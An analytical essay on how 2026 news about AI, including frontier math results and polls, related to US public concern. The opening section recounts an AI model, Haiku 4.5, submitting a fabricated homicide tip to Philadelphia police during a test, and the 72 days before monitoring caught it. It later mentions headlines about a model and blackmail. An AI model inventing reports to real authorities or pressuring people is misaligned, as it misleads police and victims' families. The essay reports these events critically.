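The police also objected to a "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident". According to Landymore's Futurism story, *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (2026), Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 8 October. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) dates the notification to 7 October. The tip went unnoticed for 72 days, and Anthropic then took nine or ten days to report it.

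The first delay happened because monitoring failed, and only the second was a choice about disclosure. The one-line summary of Landymore's article states that police had not heard for "months", which could suggest that Anthropic had known all along. The 72 days are arguably more worrying, because Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts, which it described on 9 September, had either not covered this run or not treated it as serious enough to report. After finding the new cases, the company switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could show that its monitoring worked. *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police*, a trade-press story on the website Officer, adds that police officials met Anthropic's representatives afterwards.

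Most of the headlines were accurate but left out the facts that made the incident less alarming. Landymore's headline described the police as "furious" and the model as posing as a person with information. The headlines of CBS News and of the Associated Press story by Anderson (2026), *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, reported the false tip but not that it came from a test or went to spam. Fortune ran the same Associated Press story under a headline about "real victims, grieving families", a phrase from the police statement.

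The local television station FOX 29 did better. *Anthropic AI test generates fake homicide tip on Philly police website* (O'Mara, 2026) mentioned both the test and the spam filter in its headline, and the station's second story, *AI-generated homicide tip to Philadelphia police went to spam folder* (Wilson, 2026), mentioned the filter. Local reporters perhaps had more reason to say immediately whether a murder investigation had suffered.

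None of these headlines named the model, and Landymore, who had not yet seen Anthropic's report, called it "unspecified". People who read only the headlines could not tell that it was Haiku 4.5. The incident is evidence that the testing was careless and that the model would make things up. It shows almost nothing about what frontier models can do, because Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025 and filling in a web form takes very little ability.

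### The proofs and who heard about them

The mathematical results were much better evidence of ability. OpenAI made an announcement about the Navier–Stokes problem on 8 September. On 6 October it published AI-generated algorithms for multiplying whole numbers and for computing the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies. Scott Aaronson explained in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that these algorithms need very slightly fewer than n log n steps, where n is the size of the input.

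On 26 October, OpenAI released an AI refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of simple logical conditions can all be true at once. With n variables there are 2^n combinations to check. Better methods had reduced the exponent to a fraction of n. Under the hypothesis, no method could make the exponent grow more slowly than n, but OpenAI's AI found a method that does. Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that the result came with a computer-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November.

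The New York Times covered the October result under the headline *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). The headline is fair if readers understand that the tenet was an unproven assumption that researchers had relied on. The new method can still take far too long on a large problem, and the more famous question of P versus NP remains open, so readers could easily overestimate the result. They could also easily dismiss it because nothing in daily life changed.

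No published survey appears to have measured how many people heard about any of these results. When YouGov asked about mathematics in November, it asked only for a prediction. The rise in expectations that Anthropic's survey recorded in September could have had other causes.

A survey could measure awareness fairly easily, as long as it allowed for people who claim to have heard of things they have not. Suppose 30% say they have heard that AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, and 12% say they have heard of a result that the pollster made up. If x is the share who really heard of the proof, and 12% of everyone else would claim to have done so, then

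x + 0.12(1 − x) = 0.30

and x is about 20%. Without the invented result, the pollster would have overstated awareness by half.

### The polls and the calendar

Pew Research Center (2026) published its latest figures on concern about AI on 18 August. It interviewed people in June, before all the events described above, so the poll cannot show their effect. Pew asked people how the growing use of AI in their daily lives made them feel, and offered three answers: mainly excited, mainly concerned, or both equally.

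Two other polls came out in October. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) introduces a monthly index from Axios and the polling company CivicScience.

| Poll | Interviews in 2026 | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
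| Pew | 22–28 June | 3,488 US adults from a randomly recruited panel | How AI's increased use in daily life makes them feel | 52% more concerned, 9% more excited, 37% equally both |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 US adults from a randomly recruited panel | Whether AI in the US is developing too fast, too slow or about right | 64% too fast, 8% too slow, 27% about right |
| Axios-CivicScience | 1–26 October | Over 7,300 US adults, online | Six statements on quality of life, society, jobs, growth, AI development and data centres | 41.8 on a scale from 0 to 100 |

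CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of respondents were concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

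The figures of 52% concerned in June, 64% in late September and 73% by the end of that month do not form a trend, because the polls asked different questions. A person can be equally excited and concerned about AI in daily life, think its development is too fast, and also feel some concern about human survival. She would count as worried in the last two polls but not in the first, without having changed her mind.

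The Axios score of 41.8 combines positive and negative answers to six statements into one number, so it does not mean that 42% of Americans view AI favourably. Axios interprets the score as broadly negative. The October release was the first, so there was no earlier score to compare it with.

The false tip cannot have affected AP-NORC's results. AP-NORC published them only the day before the tip became public, and had finished its interviews 10 days before that. Neither Labow nor Ortutay and Sanders report an earlier result for the question about speed, so we cannot tell from the 64% whether Coxon's resignation changed people's answers. CivicScience was still interviewing when the tip became news, and stopped on the day OpenAI released its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Comparing the answers CivicScience collected before 9 October with those it collected afterwards would be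 a useful test of the tip's effect, provided that similar people answered in both periods.

The best sign of a change in September comes from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), which reports a poll conducted for The Economist on 18–21 September. Warnings could explain a rise in concern at that time, but so could two other events of the same weeks: the Navier–Stokes announcement and an election campaign in which data centres were a prominent issue.

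### Concern since 2021

Pew has asked its question every year since 2021, which makes its series the best available for comparing opinion with the growth of AI's abilities. The first survey worded the question differently, asking about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and explaining what they do, so a strict comparison starts in December 2022. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives the results by age.

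| Pew survey | All adults, more concerned | All adults, more excited | Ages 18–29, more concerned | Ages 50–64, more concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 (different wording) | 37% | 18% | 31% | 41% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 15% | 29% | 43% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 10% | 42% | 59% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 11% | 39% | 56% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 10% | 47% | 52% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 9% | 55% | 47% |

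Nearly all of the increase came in less than eight months, between December 2022 and August 2023. OpenAI had released ChatGPT two weeks before that period began, and it released GPT-4 in the middle of it. Over the same months, AI became more capable, news coverage grew and millions of people tried a chatbot for the first time, so the series doesn't show how much each contributed to the increase.

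The three years that followed are more informative. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a time horizon on METR's measure roughly 200 times as long as GPT-4's, but concern among all adults was 52% in both summer 2023 and June 2026. If opinion closely followed what models can do, it should have changed a great deal.

Alarming news didn't change overall concern much either. The headlines about Claude Opus 4 and blackmail appeared less than three weeks before Pew's June 2025 survey, in which concern was 1 point lower than the year before. The first reports on Claude Mythos Preview appeared between that survey and the next, and concern rose by 2 points, a change small enough to be chance. Perhaps those stories reached too few people, or the people they reached were already worried.

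Pew's question is also too coarse to measure how concerned people are. It has only three possible answers, so someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is terrified now would give the same one both times. The percentage could therefore stay stable while people who were already concerned became more afraid.

The total also conceals opposite trends by age. Since 2023, concern has risen by 13 points among adults under 30 and fallen by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. McClain and Park emphasise the rise among younger adults, a majority of whom were concerned for the first time. The fall in the 50 to 64 group has had much less attention. Margins of error are wider for age groups than for the whole sample, but both trends continued over several surveys.

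Concern about AI reached 52% in 2023 and then levelled off, but some coverage missed this. In the Futurism article *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image So Badly*, Tangermann (2026) claimed that AI scepticism was "skyrocketing" because concern had risen from 37% in 2021 to 52%. Both numbers are correct, but they come from differently worded questions. Tangermann concluded that the more people see of AI, the less they trust it. That is a reasonable guess about young adults but a poor description of the country as a whole, where people have seen far more of AI since 2023 and given the same answers.

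One change in public opinion could reflect AI's growing ability. The share of adults who told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026, when Pew asked the same question again. Among adults under 30, it rose from 61% to 73%. People who expect AI to replace workers usually think it can do the work or soon will be able to. But they may also have been reacting to news of layoffs, or may think that employers will use AI whether or not it does the job well.

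### What people are worried about

People can worry about AI without any view on how capable the models are, so rising concern would not show that they know more about it. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, a worry that requires no opinion about proofs or blackmail tests. In the CivicScience data, positive answers outnumbered negative ones by 10 points for the statement that AI would speed up economic growth, but negative answers led by 30.4 points for the statement that it would create more jobs.

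Berkowitz describes this as a gap between how people think AI will affect them collectively and how they think it will affect them individually. But the number of jobs in a country is also a collective matter, so someone could give both answers while feeling secure in her own job.

Data centres are another separate cause. People who live near a proposed site may object to its noise or electricity demand, and would do so even if its computers ran something other than AI. Support for new data centres is one of the six parts of the Axios-CivicScience index, so a local dispute could lower a number that readers take as a judgement on AI.

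Distrust of the people in charge probably also matters. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% said that neither party could handle AI well, and 67% disapproved of how Trump was handling it. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah who regularly uses AI at work, complained to the reporters that the government would let companies "do whatever they want". Quinnipiac found that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. This suggests that few people want the companies to set their own rules, though someone could support such standards without thinking any company had behaved badly.

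Quinnipiac also found that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI threatening humanity. News about misuse or fraud would add to the first worry, while Coxon's warning was about the second. A poll question about "concern" that doesn't distinguish between these worries cannot show which kind of news people are responding to.

Party differences are further evidence that knowledge of the models is not the main influence on public opinion. AP-NORC found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. In YouGov's poll, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks very serious. Nothing suggests that Democrats know enough more about what the models can do to explain these gaps. The parties also differ on regulation, the environment and competition with China, and Democrats could blame a Republican president.

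Worried people are not necessarily ignorant. Most young adults use chatbots, and they are as likely to say that these tools hurt their own creativity as that they help it. They are judging from experience, even if only of a free model. But the poll would count two people as agreeing even if they had different reasons for their answer. A young adult might say that AI is developing too fast because she thinks chatbots are useless and resents the data centre near her home. A mathematician who has just read the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis might give the same answer because he thinks no one is ready for what comes next.
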